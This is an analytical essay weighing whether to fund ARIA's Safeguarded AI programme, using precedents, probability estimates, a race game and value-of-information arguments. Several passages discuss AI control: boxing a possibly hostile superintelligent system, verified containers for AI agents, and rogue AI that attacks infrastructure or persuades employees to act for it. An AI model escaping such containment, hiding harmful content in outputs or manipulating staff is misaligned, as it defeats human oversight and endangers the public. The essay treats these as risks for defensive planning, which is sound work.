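A funder could instead look at how similar projects turned out. The closest precedent is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. It tried to make the software in drones, helicopters and cars much harder to hack (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*).

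At the start, professional hackers had six weeks with each vehicle and its source code, and they found serious weaknesses in every one. They could take control of a small quadcopter drone in mid-flight. Researchers then rebuilt the software using formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying what a program should do and proving that it does so. The programme had three 18-month phases, and the hackers attacked again at the end of each.

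After the first phase, they failed to break into the quadcopter in six weeks, although they again had all the source code. After the second phase, the researchers gave them full control of one compartment of the onboard computer. They destroyed the camera software running there but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. The same approach worked on a Boeing helicopter large enough for two pilots. The flight tests took place 18 months ahead of schedule, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

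HACMS therefore produced both working tools and an application on a real vehicle. That is encouraging for the more modest kinds of success, but it doesn't raise L's chances much, for several reasons. DARPA already had strong evidence that the techniques worked, and two existing pieces of verified software, the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler, were crucial to its decision to fund the programme. The researchers could also simplify the problem by assuming that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicles. And they didn't need rival companies or governments to hold back. They hoped that wider adoption would come from military buyers starting to require proofs.

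HACMS is also just one case, and people remember it because it worked. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real results. With one success in one attempt, it gives the next programme a two in three chance of success. If nine similar programmes had failed without anyone writing about them, counting them would lower that chance to one in six.

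The seL4 kernel is more useful as a guide to cost. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code. According to Fisher and colleagues, its developers needed two person-years to design and write it, another 11 to prove it correct, and nine more to improve their tools. The proof ran to about 480,000 lines. Suppose a person-year costs £100,000 (an invented figure). At 11 person-years of proof work per 10,000 lines of code, Safeguarded AI's entire £59 million would pay to verify roughly 540,000 lines. This estimate is generous, because the effort has historically grown faster than the size of the system.

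CompCert, which translates programs into machine code, took only three person-years, including the proof. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, a compiler's correctness is easy to define, since the translated program has to behave as the original would. Second, a compiler works in separate passes, so the proof can be split up the same way, while the parts of a kernel are tightly bound together. A model of a power grid, let alone one of a whole society, would probably be more like the kernel in both respects.

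CompCert also had bugs, despite its proof. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs across various C compilers after testing them with random programs. CompCert's were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. In the verified part, he found none of the errors he had found in every other compiler, despite using about six years of computing time. The failures came from the proof's assumptions, which is a reason to keep worrying about L's world model even if proofs become easy to produce.

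### A starting point for problems of unknown difficulty

Since no precedent is very close, a funder may prefer to start by assuming ignorance of how hard the problem is. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes a simple model for problems that people only need to solve once and whose difficulty they can't guess even to within a factor of ten. In the model, a problem is solved once total spending reaches some threshold. Every order of magnitude for that threshold is equally likely, so it is as likely to lie between £10 million and £100 million as between £10 billion and £100 billion.

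Suppose people have already spent z without success, and the highest plausible threshold is y. The chance that a further amount m solves the problem is then

ln((z + m) / z) / ln(y / z),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Say that y is £100 billion and that the world has spent £100 million on guaranteed-safe AI and the work leading up to it. Both figures are invented. L's £60 million then has a chance of ln(1.6) / ln(1,000), or 6.8%, of solving the technical problem. With a 25% chance of adoption, L's chance of success comes to 1.7%.

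That is close to the 2% from multiplying the steps, but the agreement doesn't mean much, because the estimate depends on how much earlier work the funder counts as relevant. Formal methods are decades old, and the funder could reasonably count £1 billion of earlier work. The technical chance would then be 1.3%, and L's chance of success 0.3%. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper limit, but it has the same sensitivity. In both versions, the chance that one more pound solves the problem is roughly inversely proportional to the amount already spent. Both versions assume that the problem has a solution. A funder who thinks there is an even chance that it has none should halve the result.

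Cotton-Barratt warns that when nearly all of a problem's difficulty lies in one part, solving the other parts brings the answer only slightly closer. Someone who sees three of L's four steps going well could therefore easily become too optimistic.

### What people who know the plan have predicted

Several people who studied Dalrymple's plan closely have made their own predictions. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple recalls saying in 2022 that the research would take 5 to 10 years, which many people thought was far too short. He remembers Connor Leahy, who campaigns on the dangers of AI, saying that it would take 30 to 60 years and was hopeless.

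Both figures are for finishing the research and don't cover whether anyone would adopt it. We can turn them into probabilities by assuming that there is a 50% chance of success by the middle of each range, and that the chance of success is the same every year until it happens. Dalrymple's range then gives about a 60% chance of finishing within ten years, and Leahy's about 14%. The gap is large, but Leahy's range still leaves some chance of success in that time. The deadline each person has in mind may matter more to a funder, because a method that takes 45 years is no use if dangerous AI arrives in ten.

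Siméon Campos, whom Kolly and Segerie thank for comments on their explanation, estimated in 2023 that there was a 10–20% chance that the plan could become a credible alternative to building ever larger language models within a couple of years. He was estimating the chance that people would have good reason to take the plan seriously, which is a much earlier step than success. If only a credible plan can succeed, and the chance of credibility is 15%, then L's 2% implies that a credible plan has a 13% chance of working. Campos had spent more than 20 hours talking with Dalrymple, came away extremely impressed and meant to put his own time into the plan, so his estimate is probably at the optimistic end of informed opinion.

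The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave no probability when he later reviewed Kolly and Segerie's explanation, but he said where he expected the plan to fail. He found it very implausible that a good enough simulation of the world would be as easy to build as the Large Hadron Collider. He also doubted that anyone could prove the relevant properties, or that companies would accept the cost even if everything else worked. These doubts apply to three of L's four steps. A funder who halved all three probabilities would reduce L's chance from 2% to 0.25%.

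Greenblatt's main example was a factory that makes robots. He didn't think the plan could prove such a factory safe, and he thought AI wouldn't be of much use unless it could run one. Dalrymple suggested a possible answer in the 2026 interview, though not in reply to Greenblatt. Engineers could prove something much narrower, for instance that a factory's robots make protective masks and nothing else. Such a proof is far more plausible, but it restricts the AI to jobs that people can define that narrowly. The suggestion therefore answers Greenblatt's worry about proofs better than his worry about usefulness.

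Segerie returned to the plan after ARIA had funded it and concluded that it would probably not succeed in time. The 2023 roadmap had begun with four small research projects. He judged that one was in progress, general advances in AI had more or less taken care of another, and nobody had done the other two. One of the missing projects was a working example in a video game, and he thought the lack of prototypes was the biggest problem. Dalrymple had done much better at building support, securing ARIA's money and a position paper with famous co-authors. But Segerie also now thought international coordination was an even bigger obstacle than he had realised.

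### Cheaper proofs, less time

Since then, proofs have become much easier to produce. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early stage of this change. Galois, which wrote some of the programming tools for the HACMS quadcopter, tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, soon after its release. The agent could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed an expert to manage the project.

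By September 2026, AI needed much less help with formal proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, a task mathematicians had been working on for years. Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

In October, Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which is 375 times the length of the seL4 proof.

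Length is a crude measure because AI systems may write long-winded proofs. Claude's results are also weaker than seL4's. The seL4 proof established that the kernel does everything its specification requires, while Claude's proofs show that 239 test programs built from the libraries finish without crashing or misusing memory. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a modelled processor and operating system. Even so, proofs used to scale so badly mainly because they took so much expert labour, and AI has now removed much of that obstacle.

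The plan also now requires more modest proofs. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that Safeguarded AI requires a proof only for what a powerful AI system produces, not a proof that the system itself is safe. The program treats the system like uranium, keeping it in a container where it makes something smaller, such as a piece of software or a neural network that does one job. That product needs a proof before anyone takes it out of the container and uses it.

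L's funder might therefore raise its estimate of the proof step's chance of success from 40% to 80%. That doubles L's overall chance of success to 4%, which makes L worth 400 units, well above S's 270. An estimate much higher than 80% would be hard to justify, because a power grid run by a neural network doesn't come with an exact mathematical description, as a computer program does, so it is less clear what the proof has to cover.

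The world model has advanced less. Dalrymple said most of the work funded so far had been theory, including a thesis of several hundred pages due in September 2026. He expected useful tools by the end of 2027, as originally planned, but at the time of the interview there was nothing people could try. He still thinks the task is possible, because the best scientific theories are fairly simple and already cover everything that matters for infrastructure. But writing them all down in a usable form and checking them could take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, assisted by AI. L's funder has little reason to change the 50% estimate for the world model.

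Dalrymple thinks adoption has become much less likely. The research may still be on the schedule he gave in 2022, which had the method ready between 2027 and 2032, but he now thinks it would have needed to be ready by 2026 to prevent anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous AI system.

Dalrymple's original strategy also assumed that governments would require everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous to use this method or an equivalent one. He no longer thinks this is politically feasible. One reason is a late-2025 Reuters report of a huge Chinese effort to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. As long as China's leaders have good reason to think the effort might succeed, they have less reason to agree to a slowdown. Dalrymple also thinks that companies and governments have become less worried about catastrophe since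 about 2024, and that some of them would now rather race than have everyone slow down.

He still believes the method could work technically if the world were willing to wait. People could keep a superintelligent AI system in a box and give it only problems with a single correct answer, leaving it no freedom to hide anything harmful in its reply. Engineers designing a mask, for example, might add about fifty tiebreakers to get a single answer, such as choosing the smoothest of equally good shapes. He estimates that tasks people could specify this way produce 5–12% of GDP. That is a lot of money, but a country that used AI only for such tasks would forgo most of what it could do for the economy, which is another reason to expect few countries to volunteer.

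Suppose L's funder accepts this and lowers the chance of adoption from 25% to 5%.

| Estimate | World model | Specification | Proof | Adoption | L's chance | L's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 40% | 40% | 25% | 2% | 200 |
| With AI-written proofs | 50% | 40% | 80% | 25% | 4% | 400 |
| With adoption less likely too | 50% | 40% | 80% | 5% | 0.8% | 80 |

L is now worth less than a third as much as S, and further progress on proofs can't close the gap, because L's chance would be only 1% even if the proof step were certain. Cotton-Barratt warned about this situation, in which progress is made in one place while most of the remaining difficulty lies elsewhere. With the proof step at 80%, L would match S only if the chance of adoption were about 17%.

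How much to lower that chance is a judgement about politics, and Dalrymple's opinion shouldn't settle it. His opinion deserves some weight because he designed the strategy and had good reason to keep believing in it. But he has since moved to a different approach, which relies on AI systems becoming wise and good, and that may make him too pessimistic about the old one. Ammann takes the milder view that timely agreement has become less likely. Dalrymple accepts that a serious warning, clearly different from ordinary misuse, could still persuade governments to stop, though he doesn't expect one. Suppose such a warning has a 10% chance of happening, and the chance of adoption is 40% if it does and 1% if it doesn't. The overall chance of adoption is then about 5%. To reach 17%, the funder would have to think the warning was about 40% likely.

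Dalrymple has also changed his mind about how much is at stake. In 2022 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 70%, and he now puts it below 5%, mainly because recent models have given wiser answers to his questions. He admits that he can't pass this evidence on to anyone else. A funder who agreed with him would have to lower their estimates of both the probability and the value of L's success. They would also have to lower their estimate of S's value if S's benefits came from preventing an AI catastrophe too.

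He expects both rogue AI systems and many well-behaved ones, and he now wants the well-behaved ones to use the tools to prove things to each other, so that they can cooperate in defending against the rest. This plan wouldn't require a treaty or a slowdown, so the 0.8% estimate doesn't apply to it. But it would require many AI systems that people can already trust, which the original plan was meant to do without.

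The chance of a working tool, meanwhile, has probably risen since 2024, because AI can now do much of the proof writing. Funders who would value the tool alone therefore have reason to be more interested in guaranteed-safe AI than they were then, but those who wanted only a world of gatekeepers have good reason to be less interested.

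## All-or-nothing and graduated payoffs

The estimates so far have assumed an all-or-nothing payoff, in which Programme L's success is worth 10,000 units and anything less is worth nothing. A bridge has this kind of payoff, because half a bridge carries no traffic. In a graduated payoff, partial success also has value. For example, a vaccination campaign that reaches half of its target population still protects roughly half of that population.

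Whether partial progress has value can matter more than the chance of full success. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of reaching its goal and otherwise gets halfway. If the payoff is all-or-nothing, the project is worth 2% of the goal's full value. If getting halfway brings half the value, it is worth 51%. Doubling the chance of success would raise the all-or-nothing value only to 4%.

Suppose that L has a further 20% chance of a partial result worth 500 units, such as proof tools and a verified application that people use. This raises L's expected value from 200 to 300 units, above S at 270. Without the partial result, the chance of full success would have to rise from 2% to 3% to produce the same gain. The chance of a working tool is also easier to judge, because there are precedents such as HACMS. The partial result also keeps L from losing most of its value if the 2% estimate is too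 high. If the true chance is 0.2%, all-or-nothing L falls to 20 units and graduated L to 120.

The same adjustment should apply to S, but it would add less value. Even if every failure of S still produced 150 units, S's value would rise only to 285.

With the lower chance of adoption from the end of the last section, L's chance of full success is 0.8%, and graduated L is worth 180 units. For L to match S, the partial result would need a 38% chance. That isn't far-fetched now that AI can write most of the proofs, but about 70% of L's value would then come from the partial result, so a funder who described L as a bet on a world of gatekeepers would be leaving out most of its value.

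ARIA's own documents support both readings of Safeguarded AI.

### The race model

The all-or-nothing reading comes from the game Dalrymple used to justify trying to change minds. He thought the players could rationally agree to the slower, safer route if it took less than 15 years and meanwhile earned more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would earn. The model behind these thresholds is in an appendix to the plan's first version, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024).

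Two players, which could be countries or companies, race to build powerful AI. Each chooses either the mainstream design or a safe design with quantitative guarantees. If both choose the same design, each wins half the time. If only one player chooses the safe design, that player wins 5% of the time. The winner's AI may then cause an accident that leaves both players with nothing. The risk of this is 50% for the mainstream design and 0.6% for the safe one. ARIA chose the 50% figure to represent a player with as little confidence as possible either way, and didn't derive it from evidence.

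Winning with mainstream AI and avoiding an accident is worth 1, and losing to such a winner is worth 0.1. The safe design costs its users money, because for T years they earn only a share s of what unconstrained AI would earn. After that the dangerous period is over and they earn the full amount. The fraction of AI's long-run value that they keep is

K = s(1 − dᵀ) + dᵀ,

where d is today's value of a pound due in a year. ARIA used an interest rate of 5.33%, which makes d about 95 pence. Its best case, which it labelled "Reality after a successful programme", is a wait of ten years at 17% of unconstrained returns, and K is then 0.66. A player who wins with the safe design gets K if there is no accident. The loser gets at least 99% as much, because ARIA assumes that the winner would share the benefits.

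In this best case, the first player can expect the following payoffs:

| First player's choice | Other player chooses safe | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

For example, a player who races against a cautious rival gets 0.51. That player wins 95% of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which gives 0.475. In the other 5% of races, the rival wins with the safe design and shares the benefits, which adds about 0.03.

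This game has two equilibria, which are pairs of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In one, both players are cautious, because caution yields 0.66 against a cautious rival and racing yields 0.51. In the other, both race, because racing yields 0.28 against a racing rival and caution yields 0.08. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

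It is a more hopeful game than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives an example in which a country loses 1 by building nuclear weapons and takes 2 from its rival if it gets them first. Both countries build, so each loses 1 and gains nothing.

Even in ARIA's best case, the programme would make cooperation possible but not certain. With the payoffs in the table, a player should choose the safe design only if they are at least 57% sure that the other player will do the same.

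The payoff is all-or-nothing because cooperation is an equilibrium only if K is at least about 0.505. If players expect returns of 6% and a 15-year wait, K is 0.49 and each would still gain by racing. With a 14-year wait, K is 0.51 and cooperation becomes rational. A programme that cut the expected wait from 30 years to 15 would achieve almost all of the reduction needed without changing anyone's choice. At 15 years, both players would prefer joint caution to a race, so a treaty with inspections and penalties could still help them, but the model leaves such treaties out.

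The returns during the wait matter much less than its length. If the safe route earned nothing, players would accept a wait of up to 13.1 years. With a 5% return the limit is 14.2 years, and with a 12% return it is 15.9.

On The Cognitive Revolution in 2026, Dalrymple put tasks with provably unique answers at an estimated 5–12% of GDP. That is below the 17% in ARIA's best case, but with a ten-year wait, cooperation would still be an equilibrium anywhere in the range. A share of today's GDP is not quite the same as a share of what unconstrained AI would earn, which could include whole new industries. But even if the right figure were 2.5%, the longest acceptable wait would be only about six months shorter than at 5%.

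The model is far more sensitive to how dangerous the players think mainstream AI is. ARIA hoped they would come to expect a 13-year wait and 6% returns. Under those expectations, cooperation is an equilibrium only if they put the risk of an accident at 47% or more. At ARIA's figure of 50%, each player would also have to be 87% sure that the other would cooperate. If they put the risk at 5%, they would wait at most eleven months, even with 12% returns.

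Dalrymple made a similar point in the interview when he said that coordination would be very easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was at least 50%. In his old model, however, racing together remains an equilibrium until the risk reaches about 93%. A demonstration that verified AI can run a power grid might well persuade people that the safe route is short and profitable. But it wouldn't show them that other AI is dangerous, so L's 10,000 units depend partly on people believing that for other reasons.

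The 15-year limit also depends heavily on the interest rate. ARIA tried a rate of 1% for players who care about the distant future, and at that rate they would wait about 74 years for returns of 5%. Few companies would wait that long, though some governments might.

### What partial success is worth, and to whom

The 2024 plan already described graduated payoffs. The programme would have three demonstrations, one for each technical area. Dalrymple wrote that success in any one would make the programme valuable, and that success in all three would show a workable path to safe transformative AI.

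The three are less separate than "any one" suggests, because the deployed system needed a verified controller, which in turn needed the modelling language and proof tools. Partial success would therefore most likely have meant producing only the tools, or the tools and a controller that worked only in simulation.

In the May 2026 plan, Ammann names three ways the programme could have an impact. Direct impact comes from verified products that real users can compare with what they have now. Ecosystem impact comes from other people building on the tools. Discursive impact comes from changing expectations.

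Verified software is the easiest of these to value. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In its cybersecurity call for proposals (May 2026), ARIA estimates that cyberattacks cost the world several trillion pounds a year. It attributes 30–40% of this to "pure cyber" attacks, which exploit faults in code without deceiving employees or tampering with suppliers, and concludes that a robust defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year.

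That figure is for solving the whole problem, but the projects could succeed by solving much less of it. The call cites an estimate of £5 trillion in losses for 2020. If 30% of that is pure cyber, the £22 million would pay for itself within a year if the projects prevented £1 in every £68,000 of those pure cyber losses. They would actually have to prevent more, because a thief who can't break the code can still phone an employee and ask for the password, so some losses would only move elsewhere.

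Infrastructure operators, companies and the public would benefit, many of them outside Britain. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple proposed a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet. The operators would pay for some of that protection, but nobody could charge everyone who benefits when a blackout is prevented. This is a good reason for a public body to fund the work.

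A verified firewall is worth almost nothing until somebody installs it, and the call describes adoption as the programme's ultimate test. Even graduated payoffs therefore have thresholds. Going from no users to one power company may be worth far more than a year spent improving the proofs.

The toolkit is harder to value because its worth depends on how other people use it. ARIA is releasing it under open licences so that researchers, start-ups and AI companies can use it. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the mathematical part should end as a single dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. That definition alone would mostly interest mathematicians. Ammann's most ambitious comparison is with Edgar Codd's relational model, a 1970 theory of how to organise data that became the basis of a database software industry.

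If the comparison holds, this part of the graduated payoff is itself a long shot, though a very valuable one if it succeeds. A more ordinary outcome is a tool that a few hundred specialists rely on. Even that tool could fall out of use after the funding ends in 2027. Ammann lists maintenance, documentation and governance among the programme's unanswered questions.

Changed expectations could help regulators and buyers, who can't sensibly require a guarantee they think is impossible. Once one water company runs a verified firewall, a regulator can ask the others why they don't. Ammann expects this effect to build slowly but last. The effect also depends on trust between organisations, because a proof helps regulators only if they have good reason to believe it applies to the system in use. Unlike in the race model, a small change in opinion can do some good, because one regulator can act without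 waiting for the rest of the world.

### Cybercrime and catastrophe

All of this could succeed and still do little about the catastrophe that motivated the programme. Preventing bank theft is worthwhile, but Dalrymple proposed gatekeepers to address that catastrophe.

He does see a connection. He told The Cognitive Revolution that most of what a rogue AI could attack today is "cyber", and that cyberattacks are the only kind defenders can in principle stop completely. He thinks biological attacks are harder to defend against, but not hopeless. His verified mask factories would help, and filtered air at higher pressure could keep germs out of buildings. ARIA had this purpose in mind before the original strategy ran into trouble, since the 2024 plan lists defence against rogue AI as an eventual use of the technology.

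The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, was unsure how proofs about small components could make society as a whole safe. Dalrymple answered by describing more components that engineers could verify, such as the mask factories. Each would help, but a funder can't tell from a list of useful components how many would be enough, or how much any one reduces the risk.

Verified code also protects against only some kinds of rogue AI. It stops an intruder from making software do what its designers never intended, but it can't stop an AI system that the owner has already given the passwords, or one that persuades an employee to act for it. These risks seem likely to matter more as companies hand more work to AI agents.

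The projects on containing AI agents are closest to the original aim, since a proven container limits what a dangerous system can reach. But Dalrymple calls containment the easy part. He still relies on world models and specifications for the harder problem of getting useful work out of a contained system that might be hostile.

How much of the partial result counts therefore depends on the funder's purpose. Suppose only 50 of its 500 units come from a lower risk of catastrophe, and 450 from less fraud and fewer outages. A public agency that cares about both kinds of benefit still values L at 300. A philanthropist who funds only the prevention of AI catastrophe values L at 210, well below S, assuming all of S's benefits come from preventing catastrophe. This philanthropist would prefer L only if at least 350 of the 500 units came from a lower risk of catastrophe.

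If the agency reaches its higher figure by crediting L with preventing fraud, it should also compare L with other ways of preventing fraud, such as replacing old equipment or training staff. L could be better value than S and still prevent less fraud for the money than these alternatives.

### Counting almost anything as success

Partial credit also makes it easy for a funder to fool itself. Almost any well-publicised project changes somebody's expectations, so a funder that counts discursive impact can almost always claim some success. Five by-products, each with a 20% chance of being worth 70 units, would be enough to bring the all-or-nothing version of L level with S. An enthusiast for L could easily list five, and could do the same for S if they had a reason to.

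Safeguarded AI's plan included partial credit from the start, so it would be unfair to call it an excuse. But the programme's aims have changed, and so has what earns the credit. The programme has dropped the verified controller trained in simulation and added secure software. Each change may be sensible, but a programme that can replace its targets as it goes will usually have some success to report at the end.

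A funder can guard against this by writing down, before the results arrive, which outcomes would be worth nothing. For the toolkit, that might be software that only the teams ARIA paid ever use. For changed expectations, it might be a run of conference talks after which no buyer, regulator or standards body does anything differently. If the funder can't describe a disappointing outcome that would be worth nothing, almost any outcome will count as a partial result, so the chance of getting one is close to 100% rather than 20%, and the result may have no value.

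### When success does harm

Some harms from a grant become more likely as the research succeeds. In the 2024 plan, Dalrymple warned that the machine-learning work, if successful, would make misuse substantially easier as well as reduce accidents. A method that makes AI reliably obey any specification is useful to whoever writes the specification, including a dictator or a criminal. ARIA therefore wanted the non-profit doing this work to keep most of its methods secret and have a board decide what to release.

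Misuse would also undermine the race model, in which ARIA assumed that a player who loses to the safe design keeps at least 99% of the winner's payoff. The loser might keep much less if the winner could use the safe design to dominate everyone else. Even in ARIA's best case, cooperation stops being an equilibrium once the loser's share falls below about 49%, so rivals may have no reason to stop racing if the design prevents accidents but not abuse by its owner.

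ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning work, so the programme no longer poses this danger, although the danger still exists elsewhere. When it explained its change of direction, ARIA conceded that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk "dual-use" AI, which can do both good and harm, might not become openly available. Strict security at one British non-profit would have achieved little if other developers released similar systems.

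The open toolkit carries milder risks. Dalrymple expected AI companies to use it for training, because a proof checker accepts only code that is correct in every case and is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. He called this a win-win, since better models would make the tools more useful, but it could also speed up AI progress in general. Attackers could use the tools too, because a failed attempt to prove that a program is secure sometimes reveals how to break into it.

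False assurance is a danger even if everyone involved means well. ARIA acknowledges in its funding call that the specification may be incomplete, that real attackers may use routes nobody considered, and that assumptions about the underlying system may fail in use. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of a serious breach each year, and verified software removes the 40% of that risk that comes from pure cyber attacks, lowering it to 6%. If the company then feels safe enough to cut staff training and check its suppliers less often, a rise of two thirds in the remaining risk would cancel the whole benefit, and a larger rise would leave the company less safe than before.

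Harm of this kind requires some success, because nobody relies on a tool that doesn't work, so in the invented example it belongs with the partial result. Suppose one partial result in ten is dangerously misleading and does 2,000 units of harm instead of adding 500 units of value. L's value is then 200 from full success, plus 90 from good partial results, minus 40 from bad ones. The total is 250, which is less than the value of S.

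ARIA responds by paying an independent team to try to break what the other teams have verified. If such a team caught half of the misleading results before anyone relied on them, and the caught results were then worth nothing, L would return to 270, equal to S.

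## The value of information from an attempt that may fail

Defenders of long shots often point out that a programme can teach its funder something even if nobody uses what it produces. That lesson is worth paying for only if somebody might act on it. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before a later decision that it could change. If a funder has promised next year's money to Programme S whatever happens in a trial of Programme L, the trial's value of information to that funder is zero, however interesting the results.

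Unlike information, a partial success can be valuable even if no funder ever looks at the results. A verified firewall, for example, still protects a water company. Good evidence that nobody can verify such firewalls protects no one, but it could save the next funder £20 million. A funder who wants to count "we learned a lot" in L's favour should therefore be able to name the decision that the lesson would change.

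### Parallel prototypes and the riskier box

Since the early Cold War, economists have studied how to buy information about uncertain technologies. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the economics of parallel research and development efforts*, Nelson (1961) considered an air force that wants a new fighter and doesn't know which design will work. Scherer (2011) gives Nelson's numbers in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the air force can expect to spend $90 million and 58 months in total. With two built side by side, it can expect to spend $88 million and 51 months, because the extra chance of finding a good design saves more than the extra prototype costs. If each month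 of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another. An air force that builds up to three in turn, stopping at the first good one, can expect to spend only $80.4 million, but it has to wait almost 66 months. The advantage of parallel work is therefore speed, which matters a great deal if dangerous AI may arrive soon. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, thought parallel work was most clearly justified when the goal is a large advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system.

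Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, asked which option to investigate first. His example is a company that will adopt one of two new production processes. Developing alpha costs 15 and takes one period, after which it saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Developing omega costs 20 and takes two periods, and it has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At 10% interest per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Even so, the company should start with omega, because that plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. Starting with omega is worth more because the company never has to pay for alpha if omega succeeds, and can still develop alpha if omega fails.

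Weitzman's general rule gives each option a reservation price, the guaranteed reward that would be as attractive as paying to investigate the option. The company investigates the option with the highest reservation price first, and stops when it has found a reward higher than every remaining reservation price. Omega's is about 58 and alpha's is about 56. Ignoring interest, the reservation price of an option that either fails completely or pays a prize R is R − c/p, where c is the cost of finding out and p is the chance of success. A long shot with a huge prize can therefore come first, but if all the prizes are equal, the option with the highest chance of success per pound comes first.

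The example doesn't show that funders should start with L. Omega's advantage is less than 1%, and it concerns only the order of investigation, since losing alpha would still hurt the company more than losing omega. The company also needs just one process, whereas the world could use both L and S. Weitzman also assumes that the options teach nothing about each other, that nobody can abandon an investigation halfway, and that there is no deadline. Later work relaxes some of his assumptions. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, shows that reservation prices still work for many kinds of searcher who learn along the way, and *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) considers searchers who don't know the odds at all. The simpler lesson that carries over to L is that funders lose little by looking into a long shot if the safer option will still be there afterwards.

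### A £6 million test of Programme L

In the invented example, L's original estimates gave an 8% chance that the world model, the specification and the proof would all work, and a 25% chance of adoption if they did. Suppose the first £6 million of L's budget pays for a test that reveals whether those three technical steps will work. If they will, the funder spends the other £54 million on L, which now has a 25% chance of producing 10,000 units and so is worth 2,500. If they won't, the funder spends it on S. At nine tenths of its full budget, S is worth 243 units. The expected value of the whole plan is

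0.08 × 2,500 + 0.92 × 243 ≈ 424.

Without the test, the funder's best option was S alone, worth 270 units. With the test, L still contributes only 200 units to the total. The gain comes from the 92% of cases in which L would not have worked, because the funder now finds this out in time to pay for S.

Real tests make mistakes. If this one wrongly passes one in five of the hopeless cases, and the funder spends £54 million on L for nothing in those cases, the expected value falls to about 379. If the test also wrongly fails one in five of the cases in which L would have worked technically, the expected value falls to about 343.

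| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| L without a test | 200 |
| S without a test | 270 |
| Perfect test, then L or S | 424 |
| Test that wrongly passes one hopeless case in five | 379 |
| Test that also wrongly fails one sound case in five | 343 |

Testing also makes the funder rely less on a probability that nobody can estimate well. If the true chance of technical success were 0.8% rather than 8%, a funder who put everything into L would get 20 units on average. A funder who ran the perfect test first would get 261, nine fewer than from funding S alone.

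These figures depend on some generous assumptions. One is that £6 million is enough to settle three hard scientific questions, although the test would still be worthwhile at up to about £43 million, as long as the work counted towards L. Another is that S scales with money and can wait. If the delay reduced the value of whichever programme came next by more than about 36%, the funder should have paid for S straight away. The funder also has to be willing to stop. By the time a test fails, L will have staff, partners and a director whose reputation depends on it. If the £54 million goes to L anyway, the test adds nothing and the plan is worth 200 units.

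The benefit nearly disappears with the later estimates for L, in which AI has made proofs easier but adoption looks much less likely. The technical steps have a 16% chance of working, but L is worth only 500 units if they do, because the chance of adoption is 5%. A perfect test raises the expected value from 270 to 284. A test that passes one hopeless case in five lowers it to 243, so the funder does better without that test.

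A perfect test of adoption would do better, at about 311 units. If the tests cost the same and are equally reliable, the funder gains most by testing the step most likely to fail, because that result is the most likely to change where the money goes. But it is hard to imagine a £6 million experiment that would show whether every leading AI developer would accept mandatory safety proofs.

### Three sceptical claims and what would settle them

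Safeguarded AI was set up to produce this kind of information. In the first plan, Dalrymple designed each technical area to test one sceptical claim: that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, that provably safe AI would cost too much to compete, or that industry would buy ordinary AI anyway.

A working version of ARIA's modelling tool wouldn't settle the claim about specification, because people can write a formal specification that misses what they care about. A stronger test would be to have several groups of grid engineers write specifications, then check them against real blackouts and near misses the engineers hadn't seen. If the specifications ruled out the accidents and still allowed normal operation, the sceptics would have to concede part of their argument.

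Dalrymple planned to judge the theory teams differently, mostly by how much they built on one another's work and partly by subjective review. He expected them to change direction every few months, or even monthly, as they learned. This is a reasonable way to manage mathematicians, but they could build on one another's theorems for years without anyone finding out whether a grid engineer can specify safety.

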